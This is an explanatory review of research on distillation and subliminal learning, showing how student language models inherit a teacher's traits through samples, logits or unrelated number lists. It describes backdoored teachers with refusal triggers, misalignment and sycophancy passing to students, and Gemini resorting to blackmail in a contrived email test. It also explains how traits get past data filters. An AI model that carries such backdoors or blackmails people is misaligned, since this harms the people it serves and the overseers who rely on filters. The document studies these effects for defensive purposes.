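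A real student also doesn't behave arbitrarily on new prompts, because it uses the same weights for all of them. It starts with the base student's tendencies, and training on one kind of question shifts its answers to other kinds. But the loss doesn't control the direction of that shift. Two students could fit a teacher's recipes and spreadsheet formulas equally well, and one could then agree to break into a landlord's email while the other refused. A developer couldn't tell them apart from the training loss alone.

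### How rare behaviour goes missing

Samples can also miss behaviour that the prompts do sometimes elicit. Let *p* be the chance that the teacher shows some behaviour when it answers a prompt picked at random from the collection. The chance that *n* independent answers contain no example is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

If a behaviour appears in one answer out of 10,000, a dataset of 20,000 answers contains two examples on average but has a 13.5% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 answers. With the 200,000 answers in Chi and colleagues' experiment, the chance is about two in a billion.

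The same calculation limits how often the teacher is likely to show a behaviour when a search of the data finds no example of it. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. If 20,000 answers contain no example, the teacher may still show the behaviour in up to one in about 6,700 answers. At that rate, a model handling ten million similar requests a day could show it 1,500 times daily.

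Behaviour can be rare in the samples for different reasons, and the remedy depends on which one applies. The chance that a sample shows a behaviour is *p* = *rb*, where *r* is the share of prompts that call for the behaviour and *b* is how often the teacher shows it on those prompts. A teacher that always refuses to break into email accounts has a *b* of 1. But if only one prompt in 10,000 asks for this, the refusal is as rare in the data as an odd phrase that the teacher uses in one answer out of 10,000 on any subject. The developer can easily get more refusals by adding 500 such requests, but can get more of the odd phrases only by collecting more answers of every kind.

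Neither remedy works for behaviour that depends on a condition the developer doesn't know about. If no prompt meets the condition, *r* is zero, and collecting more answers won't produce any examples of the behaviour.

### What the teacher's probabilities add

If the teacher gives a token a probability of one in a thousand, a developer who samples has to ask the same question roughly 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that token at least once. A developer with the logits sees the 0.001 in a single pass. Sampling also gives imprecise estimates for more common options. After 100 answers about Australia's capital, the estimate of the teacher's 7% probability for "Sydney" has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

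Zhao and Zhu worked out how quickly the student's error can shrink in the worst case. They measured error by total variation, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to any set of answers, averaged over the prompts. With *S* possible prompts, *A* possible answers and *n* examples, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the rates are:

| What the student gets with each example | Error is of order | With *S* = 1,000, *A* = 10 and *n* = 1,000,000 |
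| --- | --- | --- |
| The sampled answer | √(*SA*/*n*) | 0.1 |
| The sampled answer and its probability | *SA*/*n* | 0.01 |
| The probabilities of all answers | *S*/*n* | 0.001 |

A student that gets only the teacher's samples needs four times as much data to halve its error, while one that gets the probabilities needs twice as much. Once the student has all the probabilities, the number of possible answers also stops mattering. The advantage is smaller when the teacher nearly always gives the same answer to a prompt. There is then so little variation to estimate that the student's error can fall almost as fast with samples alone.

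Real vocabularies and prompts are far too large for the table to predict a language model's error. But it suggests that learning only from samples should most degrade the properties that depend on small differences between probabilities. It should have little effect on a fixed opening sentence.

### A hidden refusal and a memorised exam

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two properties that a teacher might have without its users knowing. One was knowledge of a particular exam. The other was a backdoor, a rule that changes a model's normal behavior only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. In this case, the trigger made the model refuse.

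For the exam knowledge, they trained teachers on questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) or ARC-Challenge (school science). For the backdoor, they trained teachers on about 1,000 requests each. Half contained the trigger and had a fixed refusal sentence as the answer, and the other half had normal answers. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and a Gemma model they call Gemma-4B. Each taught two students, one of its own size and one smaller (Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2B).

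The students learned through four channels, each pairing one of two kinds of text with one of two kinds of training. The teacher wrote either 3,000 lists of numbers or 3,000 answers to ordinary questions from the Dolly collection. The students trained either on the sampled text or on the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. In the exam experiments, both kinds of training used the same text. It never contained an exam question or a triggered refusal.

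The table gives averages over the four students.

| Training | GPQA score | ARC score | Refusals with the most effective trigger | Refusals, average of four triggers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base students) | 26.3% | 72.7% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Number lists, samples | 29.4% | 75.1% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Number lists, logits | 28.2% | 74.7% | 5.0% | 9.9% |
| Ordinary answers, samples | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.1% | 1.3% |
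| Ordinary answers, logits | 31.1% | 75.2% | 57.5% | 31.0% |

With the most effective trigger, the teachers refused 99 to 100% of triggered prompts. Students trained on samples refused about 1%, much like the base students. Students trained on logits from ordinary answers refused 57.5% on average with that trigger, and 31.0% across all four triggers. This difference is too large to be due to chance.

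The loss formula explains why samples failed to pass on the backdoor, but not why logits succeeded. Neither kind of training included triggered refusals, so the loss didn't depend on how the student responded to a triggered prompt. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that the full probabilities carry information about the backdoor that a single sampled text doesn't show. Another possible explanation is that students generalise more like their teacher when they start from the same weights. With the most effective trigger and ordinary answers, students trained on logits refused 69.0% (Qwen) and 85.5% (Gemma) of triggered prompts when they were the same size as the teacher, while smaller ones refused 19.0% and 56.5%. The smaller students differ from the teacher in both size and starting weights, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

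The logit students learned the teacher's rule for when to refuse, but not its wording. None of them ever produced the teacher's exact refusal sentence, even the one that refused 85.5% of the time. They wrote their own refusals, such as saying they didn't understand the question, and some invented a reason by calling the trigger a typing error. The human experiments suggested the opposite, that the wording survives and the learner rebuilds the rule, but that prediction was for students that learn from text, whereas these students learned from probabilities.

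Mansurov and colleagues conclude that samples didn't transmit the backdoor at all, but another of their measurements suggests this is a little too strong. They calculated how likely each student was to write the teacher's refusal sentence after a trigger. Gemma-4B gave the sentence's tokens an average probability of about 4% before training and about 25% after training on sampled ordinary answers. That was still too low for the sentence to come out, so the refusal rate alone wouldn't have shown the change. The change may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because they didn't compare this measurement with one from a student of a normal teacher.

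### How much exam knowledge got through

The result for exam knowledge is weaker than the averages suggest. The GPQA test used 198 questions, a subset called GPQA Diamond. At a score of 26%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.26 \times 0.74}{198}} \approx 0.031$$

or about 3 percentage points. The average gain from sampled number lists was 3.2 points, which is about six questions per student. Each question has four options, so the base students were doing little better than guessing. All eight students trained on samples did improve on GPQA, which would be unlikely by chance if the results were independent. They aren't fully independent, because all the students faced the same questions and each pair shared a teacher.

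The teachers scored 56.6% and 64.7% on GPQA partly by memorization, since their training set included all 198 test questions. Any gain in the students therefore reflects leaked test answers more than better scientific ability. Students trained on sampled number lists closed about 9% of the gap to their teachers, and those trained on ordinary answers closed about 14%.

For Qwen3-0.6B, the experiment included both comparisons needed to show inheritance, one with the base student and one with a copy taught by a normal teacher:

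| Sampled text and test | Gain over the base student | Gain over the copy with a normal teacher | Most that can count as inherited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number lists, GPQA | 3.5 points | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Ordinary answers, GPQA | 5.1 points | 5.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Number lists, ARC | 6.3 points | 8.9 points | 6.3 points |
| Ordinary answers, ARC | 7.3 points | 8.0 points | 7.3 points |

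The 1.5 points for number lists on GPQA amount to three questions. The ARC results are much better evidence. ARC has about 1,170 questions, so the standard error is about 1.5 points for scores near 50%, and the ARC teachers had not trained on the test questions.

Even so, the student may not have learned any science. Mansurov and colleagues trained the exam teachers to reply with a single letter, and scored each student by which letter it gave the highest probability. A student that only became less biased towards one letter would also score higher. The normal teacher wasn't trained on exam letters, so the comparison doesn't rule this out. A teacher trained on multiple-choice questions about another subject would have been a better control.

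Training on samples changed the Gemma students' ARC scores by only −0.2 to +0.8 points. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that Gemma was already too good to improve much. That is a fair explanation for Gemma-4B, which scored 89.4% before training, slightly more than its teacher's 88.6%, but it doesn't explain the result for Gemma-2B, which started at 77.8%, almost 11 points below the teacher, and gained at most 0.3 points from samples.

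Mansurov and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so they can't show how much the results would vary between training runs. The safest reading is that the Qwen students learned something useful for ARC from the samples, and that the evidence for the rest is weak. The evidence that samples and logits differ for the backdoor is much stronger.

### More samples, and skills the student already has

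Three thousand examples is a small dataset, and a student can learn a triggered rule from samples if there are enough of them. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student then trained on the teacher's probabilities over 90,000 number sequences. It answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with those names and on none with male names. A student trained on sampled tokens alone also learned the rule, but that took 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many. Dubiński and colleagues used a different kind of teacher and other training settings there, so training on tokens instead of probabilities doesn't account for the whole factor of 50.

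Dubiński and colleagues also compared samples and logits on the same text. They built a small neural network with random weights that turns four numbers into four others, and trained a teacher to predict its outputs. No model could have learned this arbitrary skill before, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The teacher then wrote 250,000 word lists and 10,000 answers to general instructions, from which the researchers removed all digits and words related to the task.

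The teacher explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs, and a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for this text explained 38%. A student trained on the sampled words learned the form of the answer but not the skill behind it. It replied with four whole numbers every time, compared with 0.1% of the time for the base model, but explained none of the variation.

Training on samples worked better for a skill that the student already had in a weak form. Before training, the student correctly counted how often a letter occurred in a list of words 27.3% of the time. After training on 11,000 sampled answers to unrelated instructions, written by a teacher that was good at counting letters, it was right 44.1% of the time. A copy trained on the base model's own answers stayed at 26.6%, so by the standard of inheritance the student gained at least 16 points from this teacher.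 Accuracy reached 59.8% in another version that restricted training to certain parts of both models.

It is hard to tell from only these two tasks why one skill transferred and the other didn't. A plausible reason is that strengthening an existing ability takes less information than building a new one. That would fit the human experiments, where people who saw little of a method filled in the rest from what they already knew.

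### Answers, summaries and full reasoning

The number of samples isn't the only thing that matters. A teacher that reasons before answering produces a text with two parts, the reasoning *z* and the answer *y*, and a developer may obtain both or only the answer. For a student trained on both, the divergence splits again:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z\mid x)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(y\mid x,z)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid x,z)\big)$$

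To bring this to zero, the student has to reason as the teacher does and draw the same conclusions from that reasoning. A student trained only on answers just has to match how often the teacher reaches each answer, and can use any reasoning that produces those frequencies.

If the teacher's reasoning about the tenant's deposit compares the sum with months of worry, that would suggest the teacher weighs money against stress rather than recommending compromise in every quarrel. The written reasoning is useful evidence only to the extent that it reflects what determines the teacher's answers.

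Commercial models often show users a summary of their reasoning, which gives a student more than the answer alone but less than the full reasoning. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* compared a student trained on summaries with one trained on the full reasoning. The teacher, a model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra, worked on programming and defensive security tasks. Both students started from the same model, and after learning from the teacher, each had a short phase of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

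A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives the scores from OpenAI's charts for two security tests. The thinking budget limits how much text the student may produce while working on a problem.

| Test and condition | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench, largest budget, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
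| ExploitBench, largest budget, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, largest budget, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, small budget, after | 18.0% | 13.6% |

With the largest budget, the student trained on full reasoning did better on both tests than the one trained on summaries. In opaque tasks, people can likewise learn more from watching the work than from inspecting the result. Without the base student's scores, the comparison is better evidence about the kind of text than about what a student inherits from its teacher. Summaries are also shorter than the reasoning behind them, so unless OpenAI equalized the amount of text, the student trained on full reasoning had more to learn from.

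The order reversed when the students had a small token budget. On ExploitBench, where the largest budget was 520,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries led by 4.4 points with a budget of about 16,000. The other student may have learned to reason at length, as its teacher did, and run out of tokens before reaching an answer.

More detail can also be harder to learn from. *Beyond the Answer* (2026), which proposes a way to rewrite reasoning for a particular student, notes that a conclusion alone leaves out its support, while a detailed derivation may be in a form the student struggles to learn. A summary can't contain more information about the teacher than the full reasoning it came from, but a weak student may still learn more from the summary.

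## Traits carried by text that has nothing to do with them

One of the students that Dubiński and colleagues trained got better at counting letters by learning from answers that involved no counting. This is subliminal learning, the transfer of a trait through teacher-written data whose content is unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported it in July 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. The human experiments suggested that a learner falls back on its own tendencies where it has no relevant examples, but subliminal learning is an exception.

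### Owls in lists of numbers

In the best-known experiment, the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with an instruction to love owls in its system prompt, the text a model reads before the conversation starts. The student was another copy of GPT-4.1, without the instruction. The researchers asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers and threw away any answer that contained anything else. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication in which a teacher received "192, 437, 362, 144, 711" and continued with "654, 823, 571, 298, 436".

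Students trained on such lists of numbers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time. About 48 percentage points therefore came from the teacher's preference rather than from training on numbers in general.

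Computer code also carried the preference. So did step-by-step reasoning, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*.

Students can also pick up more worrying traits than a love of owls from number lists. When the teacher was misaligned, meaning that it gave malicious answers, a student trained on its number lists also gave harmful answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) later found that sampled text passed on less misalignment than the teacher's full probabilities did, and that students were less misaligned than their teachers.

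The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) recount in *Phantom Transfer* that the effect almost disappeared when a Qwen student learned from GPT-4o's lists.

The researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, from the misaligned teacher's lists. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested that the filter might have missed others. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which ones go with a trait.

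The original paper has better evidence against a leak, which a commenter quoted under *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), by Zur, Loftus and colleagues. Rearranging the numbers within each answer greatly reduced the transfer, but a number with a hidden meaning, such as 13 for a black cat, would keep that meaning anywhere in the list. Other models should also be able to pick up such a meaning, but they mostly didn't.

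Results were less consistent in open models. With Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues found transfer for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes but not for other animals. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a system prompt in only one of four models, and no transfer of a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans.

### A theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student has the same starting weights as its teacher, a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs on any data can't move the student away from the teacher. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for a version of this argument.

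Suppose training changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ<sub>T</sub>, and the student still has the original weights. Pick any inputs, such as requests to continue a list. Let *J* be the table of derivatives that records how much each output on those inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ<sub>T</sub>. If the student takes one training step of size *η* to shrink the squared difference, its weights change by

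$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \Delta_T$$

To see whether this step goes towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0$$

The result is a square, so it can't be negative, as it would be if the student had moved away from the teacher. It is zero only if, to a first approximation, the teacher's training didn't change its outputs on those inputs. Shared starting weights matter because without them, the difference between the student's and teacher's outputs would mostly come from the two networks being unrelated, and *J*Δ<sub>T</sub> wouldn't describe it.

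The result allows a student to move closer to its teacher overall while one of its weights moves away, as a model with two weights shows. Suppose the teacher's training raised the first weight by 3 and the second by 1, and the output on number prompts is the first weight minus the second. The teacher's output then rose by 2. With *η* at 0.1, the student's step raises its first weight by 0.2 and lowers its second by 0.2. Its distance from the teacher's weights falls from 3.16 to 3.05, even though its second weight is now further from the teacher's. If some trait depended on that weight alone, the student would now be less like its teacher in that trait.

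The guarantee is firmer for whatever the teacher was trained to do. If Δ<sub>T</sub> came from a single small step that reduced some loss, the student's step can't increase that loss, again to a first approximation. If the teacher took one such step towards a preference for owls, training on its outputs would move the student the same way, or at least not the opposite way.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect, and it assumes that the student trains on the teacher's actual outputs. Sampled text gives the same direction only on average, so a single token can push the student the wrong way. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) observes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples.

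The theorem also doesn't strictly cover the owl experiment. Its teacher has a system prompt but the same weights as the student, so Δ<sub>T</sub> is zero. Applying the argument requires assuming that the prompt acts like a small change in the weights.

Another gap is that the calculation holds at the shared starting weights, which the student leaves after one step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will keep moving the student in the same direction. They tested whether later steps do so in a toy experiment that Cloud and colleagues designed.

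### Learning digits from noise

The toy experiment uses a small network that reads images of handwritten digits. It has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs, but its extra outputs change too because they depend on the same inner layers. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and learns to match only the three extra outputs on images of random noise, so it never sees a digit or a label.

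Kitkana and Arora ran this 100 times. The students recognised 55% of digits on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%. On 78% of training steps, the update that moved the student towards the meaningless outputs also pointed towards better digit recognition. The overlap between the two directions was tiny, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical.

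The transfer depended on that small overlap. When they removed it from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students matched the three outputs as well as before. So the pull that the theorem describes at the first step can persist through a whole training run, at least in a small network trained for about 300 steps. Li and colleagues confirmed that transfer in this experiment requires shared starting weights.

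The digit experiment rules out transfer through meaning, because random noise has none. But the students learned from the teacher's exact outputs, so the experiment is closer to logit distillation than to learning from samples.

### What carries the trait

The theorem and the toy experiment don't identify what in a list of numbers is associated with owls. Zur and colleagues proposed that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of another. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand internal dimensions to represent them, so some of their representations have to overlap. In Qwen2.5-7B, "owl" is entangled with "087". Under this hypothesis, a teacher that loves owls would write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would come to favour owls.

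Telling the model that it loved the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%, without any training. Numbers entangled with an animal in this way were also more frequent in the lists generated by a teacher that preferred that animal. When the teacher avoided tokens with a probability below 5%, the success rate of subliminal learning fell from 60% to about 28%.

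Entanglement can't be the whole explanation. Rearranging a list removes most of the effect, even though the frequency of every number stays the same. Schrodi and colleagues found that students still acquired the trait when trained only on tokens that weren't entangled with it. Blank and colleagues add that a student with a cat-loving teacher never names the cat as its *least* favourite animal, which it might do if training had only made the word "cat" more likely.

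Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to divergence tokens. A divergence token is a position in a text where two teachers, given the same preceding text, would write different next tokens. After "412, 533, 6", for example, an owl-loving teacher might write 5 where a cat-loving one would write 8. At most other positions they would write the same token, so it is hard to tell from those which teacher is writing. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), training only on divergence tokens preserved the transfer, and leaving them out weakened it.

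Later measurements mostly support this. *Trait-Direction Drift* measured how much each token in lists from an owl-loving model favoured a biased teacher over a neutral one, and found that five tokens per list accounted for about 67% of the total. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) estimated each token's influence on the student differently. For most animals, the influential tokens were largely divergence tokens, and training on influential tokens that weren't divergence tokens did not reproduce the effect. Divergence tokens worked less well for the OLMo model. Finding divergence tokens also requires a second teacher with a different bias, which an outside distiller doesn't have.

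Divergence tokens locate the signal without explaining how it turns into a love of owls. Blank and colleagues' explanation uses activations, the numbers that a model's layers compute as it processes text. Adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations, called a steering vector, can push a model towards a trait. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that a system prompt makes:

$$v_T = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,h(\text{trait prompt}, x) - h(\text{neutral prompt}, x)\,\big]$$

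Here *h* is the model's activation on a request *x*. They measured the student's change from training in a similar way, and the resulting vector pointed in a similar direction to *v<sub>T</sub>*. Removing *v<sub>T</sub>* from the teacher while it wrote its lists eliminated nearly all the transfer, even though the teacher still had its prompt. Using *v<sub>T</sub>* in place of the prompt produced lists that transferred the trait. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed over half the trait.

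This would also explain why the models have to match. A vector for loving cats changes what a model writes about animals and, through accidental features of that model's weights, the lists of numbers it writes. Filtering removes the text about animals but leaves the numbers. Another model's weights have different accidental features, so in that model the same numbers aren't linked to loving cats. Blank and colleagues found that OLMo's vectors made Qwen's number lists harder for OLMo to predict, not easier.

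In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether traits transfer through accidental connections rather than meaningful associations. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. The noise made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas it should have weakened the transfer if meaningful associations carried the trait.

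Hadley and Gultepe's other results fit the steering account less well. Students of prompted teachers came to prefer cats but showed no sign of the cat vector. Differences in measurement may partly explain this, because Hadley and Gultepe built their vector from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues used the effect of the system prompt itself. But Hadley and Gultepe also tried and failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's lists.

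Blank and colleagues also found that a trait transferred only if its vector could steer the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rabbit and frog traits didn't transfer, and their vectors couldn't steer the model. Feng and colleagues later got strong transfer of both traits in the same model by changing the training settings. Steering vectors probably explain much of the effect in some models, but Blank and colleagues don't claim that they explain all of it.

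### An artifact of low-rank training?

Most of the experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves the original weights *W*<sub>0</sub> alone and trains a small correction to them:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

*B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows, where *r* is the rank, and *α* sets the size of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

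In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained students at many LoRA ranks on 10,000 number lists and found that transfer rose and then fell with rank. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared under full fine-tuning.

Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with that prompt, but in 0.9% when tested with Qwen's usual prompt. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable channel between models.

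Blank and colleagues also found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, but they took this as a clue to the mechanism. Students can learn a steering vector under full fine-tuning, though more weakly and less consistently than with LoRA, so the trait might be present but too weak to detect.

Feng and colleagues largely settled the narrower question in November 2026. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, the setting for how far each step moves the weights, at every rank, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared and rank 1 transferred the trait best. On 25,800 lists from a teacher that favored cats, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

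More data closed that gap. With 500,000 lists, students at every rank and the fully fine-tuned student acquired the preference strongly. For owls, full fine-tuning on a million lists gave a rate of 86%. Repeating the same 10,000 lists 40 times didn't have this effect at high ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many adjustable weights can memorise a small dataset without learning what its lists have in common, but that with more lists, learning the teacher's bias becomes simpler than memorising.

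Subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), students trained on number lists became more likely to draw the teacher's favourite things. Fully fine-tuned students still drew cats more often than the original model did.

Nief and colleagues are still right that the effect is fragile. Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the most transfer, which a developer would have no reason to choose. When they instead chose the learning rate at which the student best predicted unseen lists from the teacher, preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank. Accidental transfer is therefore likely to be weaker than the reported results suggest.

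### Crossing between model families

Number lists can carry a trait to a different kind of model, but only weakly. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training.

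Traits pass between different model lines much more easily through ordinary language. In Draganov and colleagues' work on phantom transfer, a teacher that favours some person, country or religion writes short answers to everyday requests. Word filters and a judge model remove answers that seem to refer to the favourite. The table gives results for students from three other model lines trained on answers from Gemma-3-12B. Students trained on a neutral teacher's answers scored 0% throughout.

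| Student | Named Ronald Reagan as favourite | Named Catholicism as favourite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% |

Here there is much stronger reason to suspect that the filters let related text through. In a dataset favouring the United Kingdom, the first filters missed an answer that included "bin liners", a British term, in a list of things people forget for a party. A stricter judge caught it, but transfer still occurred after stricter filtering. *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, an earlier post about the effect, attributes it to subtle word associations that different models share. It also reports that data favouring Stalin could produce a student that favoured Lenin, as one would expect if the text conveyed a general theme.

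Feng and colleagues looked for such traces in the answers favouring Catholicism. About one in 200 contained a word such as "grace", "reverence" or "discernment". A newer model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, judged a sample and rejected about half of the answers with these words and 2% of the rest. At rank 1, students trained on a new set of answers filtered by Gemini named Catholicism about half as often. This result comes from a single run, but it suggests that hints in the text cause a good part of phantom transfer.

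A commenter on *Subliminal Learning Across Models* suggests reserving the name "subliminal learning" for effects that don't cross between models, and calling the effect described there "subtle generalization". The distinction is useful because a better filter could in principle remove hints of the trait from text, but number lists may not contain any such hints.

A teacher can pass on a trait through text it didn't write. Aden-Ali and colleagues started with existing pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and kept the pairs in which a system prompt most increased a model's own preference for the preferred answer. Students then trained to favour the preferred answers. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), pairs selected this way made several different student models more sycophantic or misaligned than randomly chosen pairs did.

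People, like models, pick up hints from text. A reader who sees "bin liners" may guess that the writer is British, and someone who reads a lot by an admirer of Catholicism may warm to it. Unlike people, models can also pick up a teacher's preference for owls from random numbers it generated, mainly when they start from the same weights as the teacher. A company that distils a competitor's model normally starts from different weights, so its own model should mostly acquire what the text expresses or hints at. If a company makes both teacher and student from one original model, it may also pass on traits that nobody could find by reading the data.

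## Why removing examples of a trait often fails to stop it

To keep a student from picking up a trait, a developer can search the teacher's answers for examples of it and delete them before training. Phantom transfer showed that a trait researchers planted in the teacher can survive this. Experiments from 2026 found that traits released models already have can survive it too, and that replacing the examples can work much better than deleting them.

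### Three traits of Gemini

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* compared the released versions of two Gemini models with versions that had gone through only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. For each model, the two versions scored similarly on tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating at programming tasks. At least in Gemini, most traits that matter for safety were therefore present before reinforcement learning. This gave Google a practical reason to try removing unwanted traits by deleting examples of them from the fine-tuning data.

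In June 2026, the same team at Google DeepMind reported that filtering this data often worked poorly, and investigated why. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The first is distress. A tester repeatedly tells Gemini that it is wrong, and a judge model rates the negative emotion in Gemini's replies from 0 to 10. The second is doubt about the date. When asked to summarise documents from 2026, Gemini sometimes responds that it can't really be 2026. The third is blackmail, in a contrived test where a model handling a company's email learns of an affair it could use as leverage.

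The team kept the prompts fixed and changed which model answered them. They drew 10,000 prompts at random from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits, and made four training sets. The first kept the original answers, written by two older reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The other three used new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, with one model per set and one answer per prompt. For each set, the team took a fresh copy of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pre-trained, trained it on that set and ran the three tests.

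Flash still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail after training on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not after training on the original Olmo answers. The pattern held with answers from Kimi and GLM. Since the prompts and the student were the same each time, the difference must come from the answers. The test for inheritance requires this comparison between teachers. A comparison with the base student would mean little here, because a model with only pre-training hardly works as an assistant.

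The students' scores rose and fell with their teachers' scores but didn't match them. Students scored lower than their teachers on the date test and higher on blackmail. Simple copying doesn't explain the blackmail result, because a student that ends up between its teacher's behaviour and its own earlier tendency can score higher than the teacher only if that tendency was already stronger.

Distress, by contrast, fell when Flash trained on Olmo's prompts instead of Google's, and which model had answered them made little difference. Pre-training seems to contribute too, since an Olmo model showed much less distress than Flash after both trained on the Olmo data.

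### Deleting and replacing

To find out which answers were responsible, the team mixed Gemini's answers with the original Olmo ones, choosing between the two at random for each prompt. Doubt about the date rose steadily with the share of Gemini answers. Blackmail appeared at a smaller share, though those results were noisier.

They then picked by subject. A judge model found 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play and 734 where either mentioned a date. The team tested the role-play prompts for their effect on blackmail and the date prompts for their effect on doubt about the date, with the same outcome for both:

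| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Trait in the student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | Olmo | Present |
| Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini | Present, almost unchanged |
| Deleted | Olmo | Absent |

Replacing 5 to 7% of the answers removed the trait, while deleting those examples had almost no effect. A replacement answer trains the student to respond differently to that prompt. After a deletion, the training loss no longer covers the prompt, so the student responds to it based on what the remaining answers have taught it.

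The earlier formula for an idealised learner shows how much more effective replacing examples can be than deleting them. Suppose Gemini's other answers would lead the student to show a trait in 40% of relevant cases, and that this tendency has the weight of 20 observations. Deleting the relevant prompts leaves the rate at 40%. Replacing them with 540 clean answers lowers it to 40% × 20/560, or about 1.4%.

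DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, and that the student picks up this habit. If so, a filter that removes only blackmail would leave in other examples that teach role-play. A story told in the voice of a pirate, for instance, could make blackmail more likely even though it contains no threats against executives.

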